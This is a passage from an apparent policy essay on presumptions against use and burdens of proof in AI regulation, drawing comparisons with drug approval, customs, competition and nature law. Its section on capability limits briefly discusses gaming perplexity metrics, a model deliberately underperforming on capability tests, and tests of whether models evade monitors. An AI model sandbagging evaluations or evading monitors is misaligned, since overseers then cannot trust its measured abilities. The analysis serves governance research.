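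Agencies must follow minimum practices for high-impact uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained human overseers and a way for people to appeal. They had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, and must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

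M-25-21 is closer to a presumption against use than the EU's Annex III is, because an agency that has not followed the required practices must stop using the system. But to keep using it, the agency mainly has to show that it followed those practices. The memorandum sets no maximum error rate for the triage software and no standard of proof. It also binds only federal agencies, and a later administration can replace it without asking Congress, just as M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memorandum.

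### Training compute in the EU AI Act

Article 51 of the AI Act places a general-purpose model in the category "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps).

Developers often estimate this figure with a simple formula:

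operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, slightly above the 10^25 threshold. An official can check the calculation from the training records, and the developer can do it before training starts.

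Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may include in the notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, because of its specific characteristics, the model exceptionally does not present systemic risks. If the arguments do not convince the Commission, it rejects them and the classification stands.

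The developer therefore bears the burden of persuasion, and a public body decides. The exceptions for Annex III have neither feature. The standard of proof is vague, since a Commission official could read "sufficiently substantiated" as anything from plausible to nearly certain. Large platforms have used a comparable procedure under the EU's Digital Markets Act, sometimes successfully.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models direct developers towards evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This evidence should become easier to find as the best models improve. A model that crossed the threshold in 2024 and led the field may now be far behind, but its ability to help someone build a weapon has not shrunk, so comparing it with the leading models is a poor test of danger.

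The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the arguments it accepts or rejects, so developers cannot learn from earlier cases and outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission treats similar models alike. A presumption against use should require the regulator to publish its reasons, with trade secrets removed.

As with Annex III, the classification does not keep a model off the market. Its developer must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Omnibus did not change Articles 51 and 52.

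A compute threshold is weak because better methods produce the same ability with fewer operations. If a new method halved the computation in the example above, the model would need 6 × 10^24 operations and fall below the threshold without becoming less capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10^26 as its threshold, so it would not cover those models. The reported computation was also far below outsiders' estimates, which suggests that a regulator without access to training records would struggle to apply any compute threshold.

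The AI Act has two remedies for this. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and it can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Compute then serves as a simple first screen, since the presumption can also be rebutted for harmless models above the threshold.

### Practices that are forbidden unless someone justifies them

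One recent proposal, *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026), does presume that certain uses are forbidden. It deals with technology that infers how people think or feel. For example, an employer might receive a score marking a job applicant as emotionally unstable, based on either a headset that reads brain signals or the applicant's old social media posts. A law about "neural data" would cover only the headset, although the applicant would lose the job either way.

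Existing law has gaps of this kind. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists emotion recognition in workplaces and schools among nine prohibited practices. But the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as faces and voices, so a company that switched to analysing written text could avoid the ban.

Horiuchi's trigger applies when technology produces or shapes a score, label or other representation that someone treats as evidence about a person's mental life and that can be linked to an identifiable person. The source of the data and the provider's name for the product make no difference. A report of someone's heart rate falls outside the trigger until the software turns it into a finding that the person is anxious.

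Seven yes-or-no questions then sort the covered practices into three levels of duty and a separate group that Horiuchi calls presumptively prohibited. A practice can enter that group in two ways:

- A system infers someone's mental state and acts on it, without valid consent and without an independent human decision in between, in a way that could materially redirect the person's body, treatment, communication or choices.
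- A system infers a "core attribute", such as mental health, religion or political commitment, and does so secretly or from people who cannot realistically refuse. The result must also feed into a major decision, such as hiring, or into manipulation aimed at that person's weaknesses.

If the employer scores applicants' mental health without telling them and uses the score in hiring, the second route applies. If applicants know about the score and can choose an equivalent alternative without it, the practice is permitted but carries the heaviest duties, including validation for that actual use and independent review. If the employer controls access to an important job and rejects anyone who refuses to be scored, the practice is presumptively prohibited again, even though applicants know about the score.

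Anyone seeking an exception must prove legal authority, necessity, proportionality and the lack of a less restrictive alternative. Proving that the employer's secret score was accurate would not be enough, because Horiuchi treats accurate inference as a danger in itself. An exception might be appropriate for a psychiatric implant that adjusts its stimulation during a crisis, when the patient cannot consent and nothing milder would help.

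The design makes clear who bears the burden and is hard to evade by relabelling. It would take a lot of work to administer, since an official would have to judge whether a refusal was realistic and whether an attribute was "core" before considering an exception. Horiuchi describes the thresholds as provisional legal rules, not validated measures of risk, and no regulator has tried them.

The EU's new ban on nudification apps also contains a conditional prohibition. It forbids outright the sale of systems whose purpose is to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It forbids the sale of systems with other purposes only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A general image generator with effective filters may stay on sale.

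This part of the ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, makes legality depend on how well the safeguards work. The legislators explain that adequate measures match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. But the article does not specify who must prove this, and providers do not have to show their evidence before launch. Putting the burden of proof on providers and requiring their evidence before launch would turn this part of the ban into a presumption against use.

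### Limits on capability

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed a presumption triggered by capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, they call for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers could pass each limit only after showing that enough safeguards were in place. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew.

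Like a presumption against use, the proposal requires the developer to stop unless it can prove it has safeguards. It would apply much earlier than a rule about ambulance dispatch, because it covers the creation of a model rather than a particular use. But it lacks most of what a legal rule needs. Altman and Brockman do not set the first threshold, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty. They suggest only that the threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

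They favour perplexity as the measurement, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. If it gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The average over a whole text is the pretraining loss, L, and perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would agree not to go below a certain value.

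Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient training method. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment that calls it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in it as the basis for a limit. The first is that loss does not register reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by practising tasks and receiving feedback. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of a broad capability index. Faisal reports the figures:

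| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Outsiders cannot reproduce these scores because the index is Anthropic's own version, but public data also suggest that a perplexity limit would miss some gains in capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as among the best of these models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a limit gave companies a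 reason to put all their effort into the later stages.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies can game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. In a subtler version, a developer trains its model to have a loss of 100 on ten tokens of a 10,000-token test text. This adds about 0.1 to the average loss, so a model with a true loss of 0.80 looks like one at 0.90. According to a Chinese news report on the reply, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Kaplan thinks such evasion would cost a company almost nothing.

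The third objection is that if the law limits only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has evidence linking flawed reinforcement learning environments to some recent incidents.

Any fixed figure would also need frequent revision. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the old rate, a limit set 0.1 below the current level would have taken four and a half years to reach. At the new rate, it would take less than eight months, leaving a regulator little time to decide what evidence should allow a developer past it.

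Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still support a perplexity limit as a first step. They expect auditors to notice blatant gaming if they can read the training code and data and try to elicit hidden abilities. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, so progress would jump when the limit was lifted or broken. They would therefore also restrict research into pretraining methods.

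Kaplan would use three measures in addition to loss: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These track the dangers more closely than loss does, but a developer can obtain the first two only once the model exists. They can also be gamed, because a model can deliberately do badly on a capability test. Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors inside the companies to verify the results. Reported perplexity would need the same checks.

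For a general-purpose model, then, the law could use compute to decide who must report and capability tests to decide whether the presumption applies. The developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, and the regulator could also call in a smaller model that looked dangerous. Outside testers would check for specific abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If the developer refused them access, the presumption should apply as though the model had those abilities, because otherwise refusing would be the easiest way to evade the rule. For the ambulance software, a listed use is enough to trigger the presumption without such reporting or testing, as long as the list covers foreseeable uses and the company cannot exempt itself.

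## Setting the burden and standard of proof

Once a trigger covers the ambulance software, the legislature has to decide how a company can rebut the presumption. The statute needs to specify who must prove what, how convinced the decision-maker must be, and what happens if doubt remains.

### Who must prove what

The applicant should bear the burdens of production and persuasion, but several companies may have helped build the system. The ambulance company might have bought its language model from a larger developer and know little about how it works. The Conseil d'État, which advises the French state on draft laws, addresses this problem in its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026), an opinion on a bill about AI and copyright. It points out that a company selling an application may have had no part in training the underlying model, and suggests letting claimants use the bill's presumption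 against both the seller and the model's developer from the start.

A presumption against use can be simpler because the company that applies for permission answers for the whole system. If the model's developer will not supply the necessary records, the application fails, which gives the applicant a reason to choose another supplier.

What the applicant must prove matters more. Suppose human dispatchers rank 4 in every 1,000 life-threatening calls as minor, and dispatch software does so for 3. If the applicant must prove that the software is "safe", the law needs to state a maximum error rate, because no dispatch system is perfect and each reviewer will otherwise choose their own maximum. If the maximum is 1 in 1,000, the software fails and callers stay with human dispatchers, who make more mistakes.

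The software passes if the applicant must prove that it is "no worse than current practice". This is usually the fairer comparison, because callers will get current practice if the application fails. The company can also test this by giving dispatchers and the software the same calls. But no study can show that two error rates are exactly equal, so the law must state how large a difference the applicant has to rule out. The software might also do better on average and still miss twice as many emergencies among callers with strong accents. And some abilities of general-purpose models are so new that there is no current practice to compare them with.

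"Benefits exceed risks" is the broadest of the three. Software that misranked 5 in 1,000 urgent calls might still save lives overall if it answered at once where callers now wait two minutes. The reviewer would have to weigh the people it reached sooner against those it misranked, and a generous estimate of the benefit could make up for mediocre safety.

For emergency dispatch, the best standard is probably "no worse than current practice", both overall and for each group of callers the statute names, combined with a maximum error rate. "Benefits exceed risks" makes more sense where the alternative is no service, such as in a rural district with nobody to answer calls at night.

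### How much evidence a standard demands

Suppose the reviewer starts with the 30% chance of being unsafe used earlier. The odds that the software is safe are then 70 to 30, or 2.33. New evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing that evidence if the system is safe divided by the chance of seeing it if the system is unsafe:

odds of safety afterwards = odds of safety before × likelihood ratio

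To reduce the chance that a system is unsafe to 10%, the odds of safety must rise from 2.33 to 9 (90 to 10). This requires evidence about 4 times as likely to come from a safe system as from an unsafe one (9 ÷ 2.33 = 3.9). To reduce the chance to 1%, the odds must rise to 99, which requires evidence about 42 times as likely to come from a safe system.

Suppose, for example, that in a simplified trial safe systems misrank 1 in 1,000 life-threatening calls and unsafe ones misrank 1 in 100. A safe system is slightly more likely to rank such a call correctly (0.999 against 0.99), so each correct ranking multiplies the odds that the system is safe by about 1.009.

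| Highest acceptable chance of being unsafe | Likelihood ratio needed | Life-threatening calls ranked correctly in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 150 |
| 5% | 8.1 | 232 |
| 1% | 42 | 415 |
| 0.1% | 428 | 670 |

One misranked call divides the odds by ten, so a company aiming for 1% would need about 670 calls in all instead of 415. These figures also assume that the calls are a fair sample. If the company hand-picked easy calls, the likelihood ratio would stay close to 1 no matter how many it added.

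The first row shows why "more likely than not" is a poor standard here. It requires only that the chance of the software being unsafe be below 50%, so a reviewer who initially put that chance at 30% could approve it without reading any evidence. The target should instead depend on the loss from approving unsafe software relative to the benefit of approving safe software. With the loss and benefit used earlier, the break-even point is a 10% chance of being unsafe. If the loss were 99 times the benefit, the break-even point would be 1%.

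"Clear and convincing" evidence is a higher standard, but American courts have no official percentage for it. Reviewers also start with different estimates of the risk. One who began with a 60% chance that the software was unsafe would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13.5 in favor of safety to lower that chance to 10%, and about 149 to lower it to 1%. Two honest reviewers could therefore apply the same standard and demand very different trials. The agency can reduce this problem by publishing its starting assumption for each listed use. The statute can instead describe the studies it requires, as American drug law does when it defines "substantial evidence".

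### Clear and convincing evidence at the border

American customs officers apply a "clear and convincing" standard of proof to thousands of shipments a year under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act. Since 2022 they have presumed that goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by companies on a government list, are products of forced labour. They bar these goods from the United States unless the importer rebuts the presumption to that standard.

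An importer can get a shipment released in two ways (Holland & Knight, 2026). It can argue that the Act does not apply, for example by tracing its cotton to a farm in Texas. Or it can accept that the Act applies and try to prove that nobody used forced labour.

The second route is much harder. According to the National Law Review, the importer must also answer every request for information and show that it followed the government's guidance on supply chains. Its evidence may have to include each worker's wages and output. If Customs grants an exception, it must report to Congress within 30 days and publish an account of the evidence. DLA Piper's *CBP enforcement of the new UFLPA restrictions* (2022) warned importers that this opens their submissions to public disclosure. A company with confidential suppliers therefore has another reason to prefer the first route.

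By January 2026, Customs had reviewed more than 18,000 shipments worth $3.81 billion, according to Miller (2026) in *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard*. It stopped about 7,325 shipments in the 2025 fiscal year and, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), released about 6.5% of them, or fewer than 500. Before the second Trump administration, Customs had released about half of the shipments it detained. Mondaq's *The Impacts of Forced Labor Prevention on US Trade Policy* gives an overall release rate of about 35%, including 2025, and suggests that officials may lack the staff to apply such a strict standard consistently.

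None of these figures measures how often importers rebut the presumption. The published data combine releases under both routes, so a high release rate could mean that Customs stopped many shipments the Act did not cover. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reported in August that few actual rebuttals succeed. An AI regulator should publish the two kinds of result separately, so that the public can tell whether ambulance companies are proving their software safe or persuading officials that it is not dispatch software.

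The Act's standard stayed the same while the release rate fell from about half to about one in fifteen. Customs may have become stricter, or the mix of goods may have changed, since officials now target products with many components. In either case, a legislature cannot predict from the standard's wording alone how many applicants will succeed.

A release also covers only the shipment in question. International Trade Today's *UFLPA Needs Published Rulings, Lawyer Argues; CBP Defends Risk Modeling* (2023) describes how Customs detained later shipments of products it had already cleared, because the same supply chain raised the same suspicion. Under a similar rule, the ambulance company would have to repeat its proof for every new dispatch centre. An approval should instead cover all centres of the approved kind until the system changes or new evidence appears.

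### Getting past the first review

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if the company exceeds thresholds for size and number of users, and has had that many users for three years. Under Article 3(5), the company can respond with "sufficiently substantiated arguments", the same phrase that the AI Act uses for large models. *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2024) explains that the arguments must also "manifestly call into question" the presumption.

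The European Commission can accept such arguments at once, reject them at once or open a market investigation. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, the Commission immediately accepted Samsung's case for its web browser. After investigations, it also accepted Microsoft's case for Bing, Edge and its advertising service, and Apple's case for iMessage. Opera, a rival browser company, is challenging the Microsoft decision in court. Every company whose arguments led to an investigation succeeded, so the main obstacle was getting the Commission to open one.

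ByteDance, which owns TikTok, failed to rebut the presumption that it was a gatekeeper under the EU's Digital Markets Act. It argued that most of its market value came from its business in China, that it lacked the linked services of its rivals, and that many TikTok users also used competing apps. The *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024) upheld the Commission's rejection of these arguments. The court considered that ByteDance's worldwide value reflected its financial strength, and that TikTok had quickly grown to about half the size of Facebook in the EU without such services.

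The facts ByteDance cited could all be true of a gatekeeper, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1. The ambulance company would make the same mistake if it filed evidence that its software was fast and popular with dispatchers, since software that misranked heart attacks could be both.

ByteDance appealed. At a hearing in May 2026, it argued that it only had to call its gatekeeper status into question, not disprove it (Crofts, 2026, *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*). In October, Advocate General Biondi recommended dismissing the appeal, in an opinion that does not bind the Court of Justice. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi kept the lower court's test, a "high degree of plausibility", which is more than doubt but less than near certainty. On this reading, the Commission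 must investigate if a company meets the test, but the company must submit all its evidence with its first notification.

Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" in only one, the ByteDance judgment itself. The Commission had designated ByteDance in September 2023, and three years later the parties were still arguing about what the company had to show. A legislature can avoid some of this dispute by choosing a standard its courts already know.

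The standard of proof should also be lower for obtaining a full review than for winning one. If the two standards were the same, the ambulance company would need nearly complete proof before anyone examined its case. A company that fails should be able to apply again with new evidence, because a better trial may take another year.

### When doubt remains

European nature law sets a strict standard of proof. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 7. 9. 2004 — Case C-127/02* (2004), known as *Waddenzee*, concerned licences for mechanical cockle fishing in the Wadden Sea, a protected area on the Dutch coast. It allows authorities to approve a project only if they are certain that it will not damage the integrity of the protected site. InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, summarises the test as whether any "reasonable scientific doubt remains".

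The test applies across a network that covered more than 18% of the EU's land in 2017, so it could have stopped a great deal of ordinary activity. Two limits make it less severe. Only reasonable scientific doubt counts, so an opponent cannot block a project by imagining a remote possibility. The doubt must also concern whether the project will damage the integrity of a particular site, judged by that site's conservation objectives, and not merely whether it will harm any bird or shellfish.

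The law also lets a government approve a project that fails the scientific test if there is no alternative and there are overriding reasons of public interest, but the government must compensate for the damage to nature. Officials can therefore admit that a project is harmful and defend it on other grounds, without weakening the test for other projects.

A *Waddenzee* standard could work for the ambulance software if the claim were about its error rate in one kind of dispatch centre. The same standard would amount to a ban if it were applied to all the effects of a general-purpose model. Conditional permission is a better response to doubt where limited use would produce the missing evidence. The statute should specify when officials may grant it, because otherwise they will be under pressure to grant it whenever an application falls short.

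American export controls on AI chips show how a presumption can weaken without any applicant proving anything. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to China, and officials reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial". In December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and a similar AMD chip in return for a 25% fee. JD Supra describes the rule that followed as implementing that announcement.

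The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for chips below two performance limits. Applicants must certify, among other things, that:

- the exports will not delay orders from American customers;
- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American customers;
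- the buyer will screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access;
- an independent American laboratory will check the chips' performance.

The presumption of denial still applies to more powerful chips and to applications without the certifications. Some of the conditions concern security, but others protect American supply. The laboratory confirms only how powerful a chip is. The Bureau justified the change by citing the security benefits of American leadership in AI, and did not point to an exporter that had shown the sales to be harmless.

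The Bureau expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply under case-by-case review. So the presumption of denial had been discouraging applications as well as blocking them. A government may want that effect for weapons technology, but for ambulance software it would defeat the purpose of encouraging companies to run trials.

Under a "presumption of denial", exporters know that officials are inclined to refuse a licence, but not what evidence would change their minds. The executive can also drop the presumption without public consultation. A legislature that wants decisions to be based on evidence should put the standard of proof in the statute and require the regulator to publish its reasons before removing a use from the high-risk list. The legislature can keep a separate exception for overriding public interest, as European nature law does.

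### Proving a negative

Companies often object that a presumption against use forces them to prove a negative, and a French copyright bill has drawn a clear version of this argument. Under Senator Laure Darcos's bill, an AI company in a civil dispute would be presumed to have used a protected work if some indication made this plausible, unless the company proved otherwise. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026, but the National Assembly ran out of time on 19 November before voting on it, as Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) reports.

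The bill responds to a real difficulty, which is that authors cannot see what a company trained its model on. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. He therefore considered the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible.

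In Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), the lawyer Alexandre Rudoni argues that the bill requires an impossible proof, because no company can show that a particular work played no part in a model with billions of parameters.

A company probably cannot prove from a model's parameters that it did not train on a particular novel, since nobody can inspect them and confirm that the novel left no trace. But the company trained the model on a finite collection of data, and it can search that collection if it kept a copy. The search might miss a translation or a long quotation on a blog, but a civil court does not require certainty. As the Conseil d'État notes, the AI Act already makes developers of general-purpose models document where their training data came from. If a company deleted its records, the law can reasonably make it bear the consequences.

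The Conseil d'État adds that a court could appoint an expert to examine the evidence while protecting trade secrets. Rudoni asks why the law would then need a presumption, since the author could request the same expert. The presumption decides who loses if the expert cannot reach a conclusion.

Rudoni's other, stronger objection is that a mere resemblance between a work and a chatbot's output could trigger the presumption, and works of the same genre nearly always resemble each other. In *Amendement n°AC15*, Thevenot (2026) proposed requiring several serious and consistent indications instead of one. The Assembly's cultural affairs committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November, according to *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (Burnod, 2026). A presumption that is easy to trigger does the most damage when it is expensive to rebut, because companies may then pay to settle claims they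 could have defeated. The bill's supporters partly want this pressure. The Sénat says they hope to encourage companies to negotiate with rights holders.

The same distinction between open-ended and bounded claims applies to safety. The ambulance company can provide good evidence that version 3 of its software, used in city dispatch centres with a human supervisor, misranks no more than 2 in 1,000 life-threatening calls, but it cannot prove that the software will never harm a caller. The statute should require the applicant to state a bounded claim that specifies the version, the setting, the maximum error rate and the required level of confidence.

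Bounded claims are harder to write for a general-purpose model. The claim "This model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon" is open-ended, because a user may find a method that the testers missed. A developer can prove a narrower claim, such as "Ten specialists with full access failed to get useful help from it in three months." That shows less than the public would like to know, and the decision-maker has to judge whether it is enough.

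### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would far outperform people at almost all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in", so development would stay forbidden while doubt remained.

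The statement is not quite a presumption against use either, because it has no applicant. It requires scientific consensus about developing superintelligence in general, so a careful company could not obtain permission by proving that its own system was safe. It also does not specify whose agreement counts or how much disagreement is too much. In *Waddenzee*, by contrast, an authority decides whether a scientific doubt is reasonable. The statement also requires public buy-in, which no safety test can supply. There is a good democratic case for that requirement, but a legislature could satisfy it with a separate vote and leave the regulator to judge the evidence.

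A short public statement does not need the detail of a statute. A very high standard of proof is defensible when the possible loss includes human extinction. If that loss were 10,000 times the benefit, the acceptable chance of disaster would be about 0.01%. If the initial estimate of that chance were 30%, a developer would need evidence more than 4,000 times as likely to come from a safe system as from an unsafe one.

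It is hard to see how anyone could produce such evidence about a system that does not exist and that the prohibition would stop them from building. A drafter could make the statement a workable rule by dividing development into stages and requiring proof of a limited claim at each one, for example that a model cannot evade a particular set of monitors. Altman and Brockman's proposed capability limits have a similar structure. But evidence from a weaker model may not hold for a stronger one, so the regulator would have to decide before each stage how much of the earlier proof still counted.

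## Building an evidence standard: the example of drug approval

American drug law is probably the best-known presumption against use. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. Since 1938, Congress and the FDA have had to answer most of the questions that a law on ambulance software would raise, including which studies count, how many are enough, and what to do about products already on sale.

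### How the burden moved to the manufacturer

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had checked whether it was toxic. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI regulation that begins with this case, reports that the liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and that more than 100 people died. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the company's only violation of the law was calling the product an "elixir", a name reserved for medicines containing ethanol.

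Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. The FDA had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling.

The next test of the law was thalidomide, a sedative already on sale abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the company for more data, as Global Health NOW recounts. By late 1961 doctors knew the drug caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application. Kelsey could withhold approval without proving harm because the company had not shown that the drug was safe. But the company had already sent samples to American doctors as an experimental drug, and *Certified Safe* counts 17 affected births in the United States. An AI developer could similarly release a system to a million people and call it a beta test, so a presumption against use has to limit trials as well as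 sales.

The U.S. Congress's *Drug Amendments of 1962* added a requirement that drugs work. Under the Act, the FDA must refuse an application if the tests are inadequate, if the results do not show that the drug is safe, or if there is no "substantial evidence" that it is effective. It must also refuse if it has "insufficient information to determine whether such drug is safe".

The Act tells the FDA to approve a drug unless it finds a ground for refusal, but a lack of information is one of those grounds. This puts the burden of persuasion on the company. Without that ground, doubt would normally favour the applicant. An AI statute could borrow the clause almost unchanged. The Act also no longer lets a drug be approved automatically because the FDA has not acted. The FDA has 180 days to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing, and the drug stays off the market in the meantime.

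### What makes a study good enough

Congress did not express "substantial evidence" as a probability. It described the studies it wanted: "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance document, describes the features the agency looks for:

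- a comparison group, such as patients who take a placebo or the existing treatment;
- a fair way of assigning patients to groups, usually at random;
- blinding, so that patients and doctors do not know who received the drug;
- a clearly defined outcome that matters to patients;
- an analysis plan that the company fixes before it sees the results.

The ambulance company could meet most of these conditions. It could assign incoming calls at random either to a dispatcher alone or to the software with a dispatcher watching. Doctors would then judge how urgent each call had been, without knowing whether the dispatcher or the software had ranked it. The company's earlier study of hand-picked calls would meet almost none of these conditions.

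The FDA is wary of trials that show only that a new treatment is no worse than an old one. Such a result may mean that both treatments work, or that neither worked in that trial. The standard of "no worse than current practice" for ambulance software has the same problem. If nearly all the calls in the trial were minor, the software and the dispatchers would get similar scores even if the software could not recognise a heart attack. The company should therefore have to show that its test calls were hard enough to separate good dispatchers from poor ones.

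The FDA may also disregard a well-designed trial entirely if many patients drop out and the missing data could bias the result. A large trial may detect a real effect that is too small to matter. Even when a drug has been proven to work, the FDA must still find that its benefits outweigh its risks before approving it.

### From the first volunteer to withdrawal

After laboratory and animal tests, a company asks the FDA for permission to test its drug on people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders it to wait. Silence still counts as permission at this stage, which is easier to defend because few people are exposed and they have normally agreed to take part. The 1962 Act lets the FDA require researchers to supervise the patients and require the drug's manufacturer or the trial's sponsor to keep records. In June 2026 the government proposed a pilot programme to let first tests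 on people start sooner, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

Testing on people usually has three phases. The success rates below come from BIO, an American biotechnology trade group, which analysed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020.

| Stage | Purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Find a tolerable dose, typically in 20 to 80 people | 52% |
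| Phase 2 | Look for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Confirm the benefit and find rarer harms in several hundred to several thousand patients | 58% |
| FDA review | Decide whether the evidence supports approval | 91% |

Multiplying these rates shows that about 8% of drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. BIO found that the successful ones took an average of 10.5 years. Prasad and Makary (2026) write in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that a single pivotal trial, a late trial on which approval mainly depends, may cost $30 million to $150 million. Estimates of the total cost of developing an approved drug, including spending on drugs that failed, range from roughly $1 billion to more than $2 billion.

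A trial of ambulance software should be much cheaper and faster than a drug trial. A large dispatch centre takes thousands of calls a month, and doctors usually know within days how ill a caller was.

The FDA can be strict and still have a 91% approval rate. Companies abandon most weak drugs before they apply, partly because they know what the agency will ask for. An AI regulator that approved nine applications in ten might likewise be strict, but the public could tell only if companies also had to register the trials they abandoned.

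Under the 1962 Act, the FDA must withdraw a drug's approval, after offering a hearing, if experience shows that the drug is unsafe or if new evidence means that it is no longer "shown to be safe". So the agency needs new evidence to reopen the case, but it does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous. If a drug poses an imminent hazard, the head of the health department can suspend approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards. A company can also lose its approval for failing to keep records. A similar rule would be useful for AI systems whose failures appear only in their logs.

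### One trial or two

For decades the FDA generally expected two successful pivotal trials. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as results for a related disease. In February 2026 Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then senior FDA officials, announced in a medical journal that one trial would be the new default.

Prasad and Makary acknowledge the statistical case for requiring two trials. A drug that does nothing has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial by luck, but only about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. How much this matters depends on what share of the drugs companies test do nothing. The table assumes that a drug that works has a 90% chance of passing a trial.

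| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 30% | 6.1% | 0.2% |
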